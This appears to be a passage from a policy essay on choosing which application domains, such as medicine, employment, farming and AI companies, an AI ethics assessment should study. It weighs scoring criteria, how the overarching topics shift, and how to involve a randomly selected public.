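There are 210 ways to choose four domains out of ten. The criteria require the AI companies and a domain with little expected harm, here farming, which leaves 28 sets. In 13 of these, every feature has at least one low and one high score. If two domains must also score high for unequal power and two must score low, five sets remain. All five include medicine, school education or both.

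The last step requires judgement. Medicine and employment are reasonable additions to farming and the AI companies, because the Council knows medicine well and had no chapter on employment. The next table shows the probable effect on the Council's ten overarching topics.

| Overarching topic | Support in the four new fields | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Options for action | All four | None, since it restates the question |
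| Knowledge and predictions from AI | Medicine, employment, AI companies | Little |
| Sorting individuals into statistical groups | Medicine, employment | Weaker |
| Loss of human skills | All four | Stronger |
| Privacy, autonomy and surveillance | Employment, medicine | Weaker |
| Use of data for the common good | Medicine | Little |
| Critical infrastructure and dependency | AI companies, farming, medicine | Stronger |
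| Path dependency, secondary use and misuse | AI companies | Much stronger |
| Bias and discrimination | Medicine, employment | Weaker |
| Transparency, control and responsibility | Medicine, employment, AI companies | Stronger on control |

Job losses would probably become an eleventh topic, because AI could take over work in all four fields. The new set is also suited to examining a cross-domain harm that the Council mentioned but did not analyse in detail. If a hospital, an employer and a farm all depend on the same company's model, a fault at that company could disrupt all three at once.

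Misuse gains the most support, but nearly all of its support now depends on one field, the AI companies. Loss of skills is still supported when any one field is removed, so it is the safer general conclusion.

The weaker position of bias shows a problem with the Council's rule that an overarching topic must be relevant to all four fields. Milking robots are unlikely to cause discrimination, so adding farming would remove bias from the list of overarching topics, even though bias in hospitals would be as serious as before. A domain with little expected harm is useful for comparison, but an assessor who includes one can't also require every important problem to appear in every domain. It would be better to drop that requirement and state where each problem was found.

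The new selection would also lose 30 of the Council's 39 field recommendations, including its advice on social media, because it drops education, public communication and public administration. The selection is sensitive to individual scores, too. If medicine scored 2 instead of 1 for unchecked AI, the chosen set would no longer cover the full range of that feature. The criteria therefore can't identify the one correct set of fields, but they let critics say exactly which score or rule is wrong.

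### Costs and limits

Covering more domains means covering each in less depth. Saeri and colleagues had to accept this trade-off when they put national weapons programmes and lone attackers with ordinary AI tools under the same heading, because finer categories would have overburdened the experts. The proposed criteria don't require more chapters, though. The Council could score ten domains in a few days and still study only four in detail, and the domain with little expected harm may need only a short chapter.

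Expertise is a more serious constraint. Doctors and theologians are not an obvious choice to assess how a company contains its AI agents during a test. A committee can hear outside experts, as the Council did, but its members need to know enough to notice when an expert is wrong. If they don't, they should choose a domain they understand and explain why they left the other one out, because readers could mistake a poor chapter for a competent one.

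Mandates rule out some domains. The UN panel can't study the military, and under Article 7 of the AI Act the European Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas. In such cases, the criteria can improve only the wording of the conclusions. For example, a panel that has to leave out weapons can write "civilian AI" instead of "AI".

The hardest objection is that whoever writes the criteria influences the result. Requiring a domain where AI is developed guarantees a chapter on AI companies, which makes misuse and loss of control more prominent before anyone has looked at evidence. A critic who cares most about discrimination could replace that requirement with one about disadvantaged groups and get a different set of domains. OpenAI's five criteria for tracking risks similarly make slow harms less likely to qualify. No list of criteria is neutral, but publishing the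 scores helps, because opponents can change them and show how the result changes. It also helps to have one group write the criteria and another apply them.

### Who should choose

Different fairness goals can conflict, so the German Ethics Council wanted society to decide democratically which ones apply in which context, rather than leave this to software developers. This principle is also useful for choosing case domains, which is a similar decision about priorities. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and other members of the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, which is a good reason to give them a say in what assessors examine.

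People can be consulted about AI ethics and still have little say in which domains are discussed. *Publics' views on ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* (Machado, Silva and Neiva, 2023) reviewed 64 studies of what various groups think about the ethics of AI. Most of the studies were about healthcare and public services, though some of this emphasis may come from the search, since one of the two databases was PubMed, which specialises in medicine. A survey about AI in hospitals can't show that respondents would rather have discussed AI at work, because the researchers chose the domain beforehand.

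Innovation was a motive in 33 of the studies, meaning researchers treated the public as a source of useful knowledge. Legitimation was a motive in 29, meaning researchers wanted to increase trust in AI and acceptance of it. Few studies set out to address past injustices. Machado and colleagues also cite earlier work on the practical difficulties of public participation: it is expensive, people with different views struggle to agree, and interest groups can take it over.

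These difficulties are arguments for giving the public a limited task early. A committee could publish its list of candidate domains and its scores before choosing, and ask a randomly selected group of residents what is missing and which scores look wrong. The group wouldn't have to agree on anything. The committee would make the final choice and explain in writing why it rejected any suggestion. Random selection would also make it harder for companies and campaigners to fill the group with their own supporters.

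The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Machado and colleagues reviewed studies of people's opinions, not experiments in which the public chose the domains, and almost none of the studies used random samples. Residents might name whatever was in the news that week. But a random group of adults would probably include a few who talk to a chatbot every evening, and they could tell the committee about a use of AI that no hospital, school or authority would have mentioned.
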